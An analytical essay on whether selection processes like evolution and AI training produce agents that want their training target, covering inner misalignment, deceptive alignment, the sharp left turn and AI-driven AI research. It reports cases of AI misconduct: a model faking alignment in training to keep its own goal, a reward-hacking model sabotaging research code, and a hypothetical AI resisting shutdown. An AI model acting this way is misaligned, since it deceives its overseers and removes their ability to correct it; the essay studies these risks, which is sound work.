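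If it rains on 60% of days, a trader who thinks the chance is 50% has a penalty of 0.020. Patience can make up for this. With a $\beta$ of 0.98, the mistaken trader has an index of −0.040, which is higher than the −0.051 of an accurate trader with a $\beta$ of 0.95.

Selection also can't supply a belief that nobody has. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%, but equally patient traders all believe it is either 50% or 80%. Over time, the traders who believe 50% win money from the others, and prices settle at a 50% chance of rain, which is wrong.

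Later work narrowed these results. Massari's *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013) gave a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems, about when a trader's share of wealth must shrink to zero. The 2006 results require the economy's total resources to stay within fixed limits. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that attitudes to risk matter again when each trader is a negligible part of the economy, because one trader's consumption can then grow without limit even if total consumption can't.

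Real markets are incomplete, since people can't trade claims on most of what might happen to them. In incomplete markets, accurate traders can lose wealth relative to mistaken ones. Suppose optimists bid up the price of shares. A trader who realises the shares are overpriced expects a poor return, and may reasonably save less. If this trader saves 94% of their wealth each year, the optimists save 97%, and both earn 5%, the accurate trader's wealth shrinks by 1.3% a year while the optimists' grows by 1.9%.

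### What holds in all three processes

Evolution, markets and training all tend to remove waste if it actually occurs, lowers the measure, and has a less wasteful alternative within reach. More specific kinds of rationality need further conditions:

| | Evolution | Markets | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not paying to go in circles | The cost in offspring is large enough to stand out from chance | Other traders can exploit the cycle | The situation occurs in training and lowers the score |
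| Limiting stakes to keep growing | The same event hits all carriers of a gene | Traders reinvest their own winnings | The score is the logarithm of wealth |
| Accurate probabilities | Errors change behaviour in ways that cost offspring | Markets are complete and traders equally patient | The loss scores probabilities, as in pretraining |

A selection process has to score probabilities as well as actions to produce accurate beliefs. Suppose fleeing reduces a bird's fitness by 1 unit and a hawk's attack reduces it by 100. The bird should flee whenever the chance of a hawk is above 1%. If the real chance is 5%, a bird that believes the chance is 50% still flees, as it should, so selection doesn't correct the belief. Reinforcement learning can leave similar errors in place when it rewards only the final action.

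We can therefore expect a heavily trained AI to be hard to exploit in situations like those it trained on, but its preferences may be inconsistent in situations that never came up in training. Even if its preferences were fully consistent, we would learn little about its goals, because an agent can have accurate beliefs and consistent preferences while wanting almost anything, including something its developers never intended to reward.

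## The argument that trained minds will not want what they were trained for

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet many people use contraception. Some writers on AI see a warning in this. If selection for one thing produced minds that want other things, training an AI toward a goal may also produce an AI that wants something else. The argument has four steps:

1. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness alone.
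2. Once humans could pursue other things at the expense of fitness, they did.
3. AI training resembles evolution in the respects that led to this.
4. So a trained AI will pursue something other than its training target.

The predicted result is inner misalignment. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the idea its standard form. They ask when training, which is an optimizer, will produce a model that is also an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans for ones that score well on a goal of its own. In their notation, training picks the parameters $\theta$, and the model picks its behaviour $\pi$:

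$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathrm{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathrm{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here $O_{\text{base}}$ is the training target and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the model's own goal. The model's goal doesn't appear in the first formula, so training affects that goal only through the behaviour it produces. A cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors will score well in training. If it later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do that to have more to sweep.

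Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the idea, and give the decision not to have children as a possible example. In a footnote they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they don't expect it to withstand close scrutiny. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it more. They say most people don't care about genetic fitness itself, but about things that used to go along with it, such as friendship, love and children.

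The argument can have a weak conclusion, that selecting for X need not produce a mind that wants X, or a strong one, that it almost never does. A single clear case is enough for the weak conclusion, but the strong one also requires that the human case be typical.

### Are humans misaligned with fitness?

If a couple could raise six children but choose to have two, they pass on a third as many copies of their genes as they could have. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) adds a thought experiment in which someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that steers you toward safe places with plenty of food more efficiently. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept, but most people would refuse without first estimating how many grandchildren they would have.

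Jacob Cannell argues the opposite in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Cannell measures a species' evolutionary success by the number of copies of its genes, and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to stop animals from reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out this way, but nobody has found any. Cannell adds that contraception did not arrive suddenly, since people had devices like condoms at least 5,000 years ago.

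A commenter called TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. For example, the bullying hens spread through their coop while its egg production fell. On a relative measure, the average fitness of humans is 1 whether there are ten thousand or eight billion, so neither the size of the human population nor a falling birth rate across the whole species can show whether humans are aligned with fitness. The useful comparison is between what individual people do and what they could do.

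TekhneMakre makes that comparison in a later dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Few men try to donate sperm, although it would be an easy way to have more children. Cannell mentions exceptions, including men who committed serious crimes to father children through donation, and points out that in many species most individuals never reproduce. But an animal that leaves no young has usually tried to reproduce. TekhneMakre asks whether an individual would have left more young simply by trying, and many people clearly would have.

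Cannell's stronger point is that a population can do well even if most of its members are off target, because their errors partly cancel out. This would be reassuring if many AIs with different goals shared the world. Cannell accepts that it would be much less reassuring if one AI suddenly took control, and compares that to one medieval person taking over the world by magic. Cannell gives a 50% to 90% chance that a world ruled by that person would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness.

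In *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), the blogger peralice objects to how people describe evolution's target, arguing that selection favours inherited traits, not the molecules that encode them. Animals could fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA using almost no extra resources, but they don't, and human red blood cells discard theirs altogether. A parent who wants children that resemble them therefore wants roughly what selection favours, even if the parent has never heard of DNA.

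peralice also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today, because other interests led people to build industrial civilisation. One reader replied that nobody could measure this, whereas we can measure how many babies people have, which is far more than chance would produce and far fewer than they could have. The reader would probably call an AI with a similar relationship to its training signal misaligned.

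So the second step holds if it means that people regularly trade fitness for other things, but not if it means that human desires have little to do with fitness, since most people still want children and look after them. Soares accepts that people care about their children but doesn't find this comforting, because two goals that mostly agree in ordinary circumstances can lead to very different actions when someone has the power to pursue either to the limit. He thinks a future shaped by an AI that valued goodness only as much as humans value fitness would not be particularly good. His claim is about powerful optimizers in general, and human birth rates are weak evidence for it.

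### A deployed system or a fresh training run

The usual version of the argument treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this is a mistake because human brains learn throughout life. The genome of a child born today sets up a learning process, and that process trains the child's brain on modern experiences.

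Suppose engineers train a language model on English text, then run the same code from scratch on French text. The second model writes French, but that doesn't mean the first model failed to generalise. Pope thinks the differences between ancient and modern people likewise come from two separate training runs, so they don't show how one trained system behaves when its circumstances change.

Contraception doesn't fit this picture completely. The United States approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and within five years millions of American women were taking it. Nearly all of them had grown up without it, so their circumstances changed after they had learned much of what they wanted. But fitness was never one of the goals they had learned. They wanted a certain number of children, among other things, and the pill made it easier to stop at that number, so the same desires now led to fewer births.

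Pope considers learning within a lifetime a much better guide to AI than evolution. In that comparison, the training target corresponds to whatever the brain's reward system responds to, which adults only sometimes want. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, says he does not want to take cocaine, although it would strongly trigger his reward system. But he thinks that over longer periods societies drift toward things that trigger innate drives more directly than anything before them, such as ice cream, video games and fentanyl.

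Byrnes agrees with Pope that the genome resembles the code for training a model, and that learning during life resembles the training. He still thinks the human case contains a warning, which he illustrates with a story about a minor goddess called Ev. Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, including an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar. She tests them in Africa, where they do well, then leaves and comes back in 2025.

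Human drives still work as they evolved to, but they evolved for a world that humans have since transformed. People now drink Coca-Cola and explore imaginary landscapes without leaving the sofa. Some also alter their evolved traits, taking Ozempic because they don't like how hungry they are and hormonal birth control because they don't like how fertile they are.

In this version, evolution is no longer the trainer, so Pope's objection doesn't apply. The mistake is to write a reward function for one world and let a learner pursue it in another. The same problem could arise with an AI that kept learning from a fixed reward while changing the world around it. A chatbot whose parameters stay fixed after training is less exposed, though it can still meet new situations. Developers can also watch their systems, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. Byrnes considers this a major difference, but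 he doubts that tests before release can show what an AI will want after years of discovering new options.

### What a genome cannot spell out

Evolution may have failed to make humans want fitness because it had no practical way to do so. Genes can't contain a sentence that the brain will read, even though the human genome holds about 750 megabytes and an instruction such as "have as many surviving descendants as possible" takes only 46 bytes. Genes guide how a brain grows, long before it has learned any concepts, so they would have to attach a desire to an idea that the brain might form 20 years later, in whatever language and culture it grew up in.

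peralice concludes that the human case says very little about AI. Some possible brains would want fitness above all else, but there may be no genome of reasonable size that reliably builds one. Gradient descent adjusts the equivalent of the brain directly. Evolution's task was more like trying to give an AI a goal by choosing only the layout of its network and a few training settings, which no developer attempts.

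Hubinger and colleagues had already described this bottleneck in 2019, and they gave two further reasons why evolution produced substitutes. Early humans could not have worked out from their senses that DNA existed, so an innate desire to spread it would have needed an innate model of it. Food and pain are much easier to specify because the senses detect them directly. Wanting fitness would also have required a lot of thought. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing 20 years later, whereas disliking pain makes that calculation unnecessary.

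These obstacles are smaller for a language model, which already has concepts like honesty and helpfulness from pretraining and can judge whether an answer is helpful without a long chain of reasoning. The bottleneck is therefore a good reason to think developers have a better chance than evolution had.

But Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason, independent of genomes, to expect substitute goals. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given what the other parts currently do. Suppose a robot's developers reward it for keeping people comfortable, and clean floors make people comfortable. The robot first has to learn how its actions produce clean floors, which earns reward at once. Learning how clean floors affect people becomes useful only after that. Training may therefore first produce a robot that wants clean floors, and only later, if at all, one that wants people to be comfortable.

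A model that understands its training target can also pursue it to protect a different goal, which our ancestors could not do. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid, while its training rewards it for reaching corner A. There are five rounds, and the developers can change the agent only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that knows all this and cares about all five rounds will behave perfectly in training.

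In deceptive alignment, a model with a different goal imitates one that has adopted the training target. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, understand the training target, and expect that the developers will eventually stop changing it. This has no close parallel in human evolution, because our ancestors didn't know that selection was happening and could not have waited for it to end. A model whose weights can represent the training target could therefore adopt that target or only imitate a model that has.

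### Why a narrow genome may have made people kinder

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* they argue that the difference should make us less hopeful. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. A small genome could not hold a complete guide to faking friendship, including when a lie is safe. Genes that built people who really cared about their friends were a simpler way to get the same behaviour.

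People had to appear honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when they could get away with lying, which helped some of them come to care about honesty for its own sake. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour in many more ways, most of which need not involve caring about anyone.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same supplement, gives a similar account of empathy. An ape that wants to predict other apes can use its own brain as a model, since their brains work similarly. The ape then feels some of what it imitates, which may be why people wince when they see a rock fall on someone else's toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about humans from the outside. It can predict what a kind person will say without being kind, just as it can predict what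 a drunk person will say without being drunk.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the account of empathy as a guess, and say the real story is probably more complicated. Their broader point, that human kindness had particular causes and training lacks several of them, is easier to defend. Most other animals evolved without human kindness. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered.

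Yudkowsky and Soares may seem to use evolution only when it supports pessimism. If evolution and training are too different for human kindness to carry over to AI, it is unclear why human misalignment should. peralice makes a related complaint, that people treat the analogy as an accurate guide to training until someone challenges it, and then as just a metaphor. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that predicting kindness requires more evidence than predicting misalignment, because kindness is one specific outcome, while "something other than what the developers wanted" covers a vast number of outcomes.

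That reply, though, now relies on counting possible goals instead of on evolution, and the count matters only if training has no strong tendency toward the intended goals. Pretraining may create such a tendency. A model that has learned to write kind characters, along with thousands of others, already has much of what it needs to act like a kind one. Adopting that character throughout could be a smaller change than learning a separate friendly response for every situation. Experiments are needed to find out whether training works this way.

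### How much one case can show

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes the weak conclusion. peralice, for example, does not object to it and thinks it is about the strongest claim that evolution can support.

The strong conclusion needs much more. Evolution has produced one species with humanlike general intelligence, so the human case is a single trial. Suppose we treat AI training as another trial of exactly the same kind and begin with no idea how often such trials fail. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, gives the chance that the next trial fails as

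$$\frac{\text{failures} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2} = \frac{1 + 1}{1 + 2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A two-in-three risk would be alarming, but it is far from "almost always". The real evidence is also weaker than that figure implies, because training differs from evolution in all the ways above and it is debatable whether the human trial counts as a complete failure.

In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia objects that the strong conclusion contradicts everyday experience, since engineers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get networks that do them. A defender of the argument can answer that it predicts success on familiar tasks, just as human drives served fitness well in the environment that shaped them. The disagreement is about what happens in situations unlike those in training.

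A reader of peralice's essay stated that worry without mentioning evolution. We can't tell from a low loss how a network achieves it, so we can't safely infer what the network will do in new situations without studying it. This is a sound reason for caution, but it supports the claim that we don't know what the model wants better than the claim that the model wants the wrong thing.

peralice compares the evolutionary argument to estimating the deaths in a war. Before a war starts, the record of past wars is a reasonable guide. Once it is under way, even poor reports from the war itself are worth more. In 2005, when nobody had trained a capable AI, human evolution was a reasonable place to start. Researchers can now train models on one set of tasks and observe what they do on others.

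### What happens when researchers test it

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to fool the tests that check computer code, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic that were open to such tricks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When they asked it to work on the code for their own research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

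Nothing in the training rewarded sabotage, so this is direct evidence for the weak conclusion. It also shows how a flaw in the reward can lead to something worse than the flaw. But MacDiarmid and colleagues had chosen tasks that were easy to cheat on and had told the model about the tricks, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks also prevented most of the damage. The model still cheated, but the habit no longer spread into sabotage and deception. The reward and the rewarded behaviour were the same in both cases. Cheating probably pushed the model toward a generally dishonest character only when it went against instructions. Natural selection has no counterpart to this, because telling an animal that a behaviour is allowed does not change what its genes do.

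This result is some evidence against the view that a network is a collection of separate patterns. If the model had learned only a set of tricks for passing tests, we would have little reason to expect it to start sabotaging research. Here a character spread from one task to others and did harm, which suggests that good behaviour might spread too.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of that in experiments on older Claude models, reported in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a quite different task, a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour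 in separate audits.

In these experiments, how far the training carried over depended on what the model practised, which fits neither the strong conclusion nor the view that developers simply get what they train for. The narrowest training was the most like natural selection, because it favoured the right behaviour in particular situations. The more successful kinds gave the model reasons and examples that it could apply elsewhere, which evolution could not give our ancestors.

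Good behaviour does not always carry over this well. MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave their cheating model standard safety training on ordinary chat conversations. It then behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent on longer tasks.

Poor generalisation of this kind is a different problem from the one in the evolutionary argument. A model that is polite in conversation and careless as an agent may just have learned different habits for different settings, without having a single goal that conflicts with its training target. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with a model that has a goal of its own and pursues it competently in new situations. The sabotage in the 2025 experiment looks more like that, but the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model was pursuing a lasting goal or playing a dishonest character.

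Failures in these tests are easier to interpret than successes. If a model sabotages code that its developers wanted it to improve, its training has clearly not produced what they intended. But a model that behaves well in every test may have the intended goal, a different goal that produces the same behaviour in those tests, or a hidden goal and enough understanding to wait before acting on it. Each new kind of test can rule out some of the different goals, but it is less effective at ruling out a hidden one if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

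## The sharp left turn

Nate Soares expects the most serious failures in models far more capable than any that exist, which researchers can't test. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some team would eventually train an AI that works well far outside the situations it was trained on. It would master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in its most skilled feats, and could then threaten the whole world more or less alone. Its alignment, meaning how far it pursues what its developers intended, would fail at the same time. Soares calls this the sharp left turn.

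The prediction has two parts, and either could be true without the other. An AI's abilities might jump while its goals stay as its developers intended, or its goals might drift from what they intended as its abilities improve in many small steps.

### What the human case would show

For the first half, Soares points to how far humans went beyond anything selection had favoured. Nobody's ancestors had more children because they were good at rocket engineering, yet humans landed on the Moon. A graph of the highest speed, altitude or cargo weight any animal had achieved over time would bend sharply upward once humans started building machines. Chimpanzees, our close relatives, have done nothing similar.

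For the second half, he points out that human desires still differed from genetic fitness after people became able to reason about fitness. He writes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly anyone wants to replace the enjoyment of a good meal with a calculation about descendants.

A sharp left turn could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs better versions of itself, but he is not mainly thinking of that. Humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

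### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope agrees that humans made a sharp left turn, but thinks it had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, and in Pope's account nearly all of that learning disappears when they die. Humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope estimates how much difference this makes:

1. A brain makes at least two learning updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion.
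2. In the same period, natural selection updates the genome once.
3. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, about 120,000 updates' worth survives.

Culture would then advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks this favors selection, but it may not. Under the bound from Hledík and colleagues, a sexual population of 10,000 could gain up to 600 bits per generation. If a brain update is worth only one bit, culture's lead falls to a factor of 200. That is still large, so the argument can hold despite big errors in its inputs.

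Culture also fits the dates better than genes do. People began farming about 12,000 years, or 600 generations, ago. Even a gene with a 3% advantage needs longer than that to spread to everyone in a population of 100,000, so genetic change can't account for much of what has happened since.

On this account, our ancestors' brains became better at learning smoothly, without a sudden jump, and the improvement had little effect until people could build on what earlier generations had learned. Culture then let people use a huge capacity for learning that had been going to waste.

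AI training wastes far less because each step builds on what the previous steps learned. Developers discard a model's parameters when they train its successor from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses much more computation than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models combined used only about 11% as much as the newest, so developers lose little by discarding what those models learned.

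Pope argues that to repeat what evolution did, developers would have to build an inner learner whose training objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that builds it, and let it run without supervision. They would have no reason to do this, even if they cared only about performance. In experiments with training one learning process inside another, one method used 10 to 40 times more computation for the inner process than for the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

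### How much was really lost at death?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replies in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that animals were passing on what they learned long before humans existed. Young animals copy their parents, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a movement and when it sees another animal make it. Kulveit thinks this gives monkeys a high-capacity way to learn by imitation. If monkeys already had the means to get the gains from cultural transmission that Pope calls a "free lunch", it is odd that those gains were still available to humans.

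Kulveit suggests that something else may have changed first and made passing on knowledge more worthwhile. It might have been fire, which lets the body use less energy on digestion, or better coordination, or culture itself, which Kulveit describes as a second evolutionary search running across many brains. We can't tell which by studying modern humans, because their genes have been adapting to culture for some ten thousand generations. The traits that suit them to culture may have evolved after it began, just as chihuahuas' harmlessness is a result of domestication and not the reason their ancestors were domesticated.

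One commenter objected that none of these animal channels can carry general knowledge about the world. A monkey can copy how another monkey cracks a nut, but it can't learn why the method works. The commenter argued that only symbolic language could carry enough to outweigh the knowledge lost with each death. Kulveit answered that this supports the case for a sudden change, because language is more like code than a quantity of data, and an animal either has the code or doesn't.

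Pope's account can accommodate part of Kulveit's criticism, because it depends on the fraction of knowledge that survives, and passing on knowledge with heavy losses may be almost as bad as not passing it on at all. By the earlier formula, a species that keeps half its gains each generation can never accumulate more than one generation's worth of improvement, while one that keeps 99% can reach 99 generations' worth. Another commenter on Kulveit's essay says that Neanderthal stone tools stayed functionally identical for half a million years, which is what we would expect of a species stuck at a low ceiling. But the essay's readers disagree about when humans rose above that ceiling. One sees only a moderate advantage over other hominids when *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, and thinks farming is a better candidate for the sharp turn.

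A reader of Pope's essay asked why, if culture removed the bottleneck, a second jump followed when people began to farm. The answer may be that larger populations contain more people who can invent things and remember them. The human jump would then be a series of feedback loops rather than the removal of one obstacle, and it would be harder to say that AI lacks whatever caused it.

### Can an event we understand still be evidence?

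Pope concludes from his explanation that if we know what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, then evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. He gives the example of a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can't learn anything about the safety of their own fuel tanks from those explosions.

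Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that a sharp left turn in AI would surely seem less likely if humans had gained abilities slowly and steadily over millions of years and had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. Since history went differently, he argued, it must make a sharp left turn seem more likely. As for the hubcaps, he replied that if a leading carmaker had used landmines, we would have reason to worry about how carefully carmakers work.

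How much the human case should count depends on how sure we are that Pope's explanation is complete. If it is complete, the human jump is no evidence about AI. If it is incomplete, suppose the human jump doubles the odds of an AI jump. Someone who began with a 20% chance of an AI jump should then move to about 23% if they are 80% sure the explanation is complete, and to about 27% if they are 50% sure. So Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence, but it changes the forecast only a little unless Pope is badly wrong. Kulveit's essay gives reasons to be less confident in Pope's explanation, so the two replies support each other.

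Pope accepts that AI could progress very fast by two routes. AI systems could do AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do, or they could seek out new training data that gives them new abilities. Mowshowitz thinks both closely parallel what humans did, since culture consists largely of people working out how to train other people and creating material to train them with.

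The two also disagree about how fast progress must be to count as a sharp turn. Pope expects neither route to start a process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it, as culture did, and thinks developers could experiment along the way. Mowshowitz notes that farming societies lasted millennia, industrial ones centuries, and the information age decades. Compared with those periods, a few years from human-level AI research to vastly superhuman AI would be abrupt enough to count.

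### The conditions for a jump

The general mechanism is that an outer process builds an inner one that improves faster than the outer process can improve it, and the inner process's gains accumulate. Both speed and accumulation are necessary, because a fast learner that keeps forgetting soon reaches a ceiling, and the outer process can keep up with a slow learner even if it remembers everything.

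A small change can switch a system from one kind of behaviour to the other. Suppose each generation adds 5% to the knowledge it inherits and then loses 6% in passing it on. Knowledge changes by a factor of $1.05 \times 0.94 = 0.987$ per generation, so it shrinks until people have only what they can rediscover in a lifetime. If the loss falls to 3%, the factor becomes $1.05 \times 0.97 = 1.0185$, and knowledge grows more than 9,000-fold in 500 generations. Each brain is barely better than before, so an observer who measured only brains would have had little warning of this growth.

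In a 2025 review of the debate, Steven Byrnes argues that progress requires people to generate and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope's calculation covers only how ideas are generated and passed on. Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody outside gave them new data or checked their proofs. They can tell which ideas make sense, and their judgment improves as they work.

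An AI can learn in a similar way where something outside it determines whether its attempts succeed, as the rules do in chess and proof-checking software does in mathematics. Law, military strategy and business have no such checker. Byrnes expects a sharp left turn when AI systems can select and accumulate ideas in any field without people doing it for them. In 2025 he thought publicly available models could not yet do this to any significant degree. He guessed that the change would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

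This differs from AI improving its own design. Over the past 100,000 years, humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. Language models, by contrast, have improved mainly because people kept giving them more data, more computation and better training methods.

### Learning that outlasts a session

In-context learning is the closest thing a language model has to an animal's learning within its lifetime. One example can be enough to teach the model a new word or rule, but it normally loses what it learned when the session ends. Kulveit's test was to explain something new to GPT-4, open a new chat window and check whether its answers still reflected the explanation.

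In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, and that they improved almost as much as people did. So the inner process can now learn from practice, but ten playthroughs of one game can't show whether the gains would keep building up over months of varied work.

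Lasting memory could supply the missing accumulation of knowledge. If 10,000 copies of an agent share a set of notes, a lesson one copy learns on Monday can help all of them on Tuesday, faster than any human culture spreads a skill. The copies would still need to tell good lessons from bad ones. An agent that wrote down every trick that worked once would fill the notes with flukes, and later copies would build on them.

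Developers can also train the next model on records of what earlier ones learned, which moves the gains into the parameters. This is close to Pope's second route. He considers it riskier than AI research on training methods, because a model gets its values much more from its data than from its architecture, and repeated training on data that models generate themselves could change those values in strange ways. He still thinks the risk is manageable, partly because an AI can't make much progress in a new field without running experiments. Byrnes disagrees with that last point because some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, so an AI with good judgment might learn a great deal from existing data.

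### AI systems doing AI research

AI research done by AI is the candidate with the most evidence. The *Technical primer* from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a loop in which more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published that October by the research group Epoch AI, reports a test of whether a model could go through the whole process alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. They had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in a paper neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

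On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced this to 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved it by copying older methods. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of the original result, so both coming up with ideas and carrying them out were difficult.

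Results are similar on research questions without a clear score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

AI does much better on narrow tasks that can be checked automatically, such as training an image classifier as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found mostly small improvements, such as cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable started from a better solution and added new ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that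 OpenAI also had Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying the pace of progress inside Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main statistical estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

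METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, that means it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubled pace is compatible with Epoch's poor results, because AI can speed up a project without being able to run one. Suppose engineering takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 46% as long, so research moves 2.2 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, research would move only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still need the other 40% of the time to choose questions and judge results. A much larger speed-up would require AI to do that work too, and the agents in both tests failed at it.

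One measurement of speed also doesn't show whether the loop will keep accelerating. Suppose each new generation of models makes research 25% faster, but the next improvement is 10% harder to find. If the first generation takes 12 months, the next two take 10.6 and 9.3, so progress accelerates. If each improvement is instead 30% harder to find, the times are 12, 12.5 and 13 months, and progress slows even though the models keep getting better at research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

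So Pope's first route to fast progress seems to have opened, but with a speedup of about 2x rather than 100,000x. Humans escaped the pace of natural selection, whereas Anthropic's models are accelerating the outer process itself by speeding up the people and the training runs that produce their successors. Developers can still slow that process down, though that would change if the models took over the judging.

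Developers might not notice the change at once. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

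### Would alignment follow?

The second half of Soares's claim depends on a difference between abilities and goals. Many kinds of training lead to the same accurate ways of thinking, because an agent with false beliefs fails at almost anything it tries. Soares compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into from many directions. But thinking well doesn't determine what an agent is trying to achieve, and no similar force pulls its goals toward the ones its developers wanted.

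He imagines a company that trains an AI to avoid wishful thinking and to let its operators shut it down. Both kinds of training seem to work. When the AI becomes far more capable, it still avoids wishful thinking, which would hinder it in pursuing any goal, but it no longer accepts being shut down, because that would hinder it too.

The opposite view is that alignment should generalise further than ability. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Most people don't know how to make a deadly new virus, for example, but strongly oppose anyone making one. If developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences already cover many things the AI can't yet do.

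Byrnes thinks each side is right about a different situation. If people stay involved, they can give feedback on each new option as the AI discovers it. An AI that makes a thousand discoveries alone may end up with concepts and options that its original training never covered, and it might then stop being obedient. He leans toward pessimism because he expects developers to build AIs that make discoveries alone.

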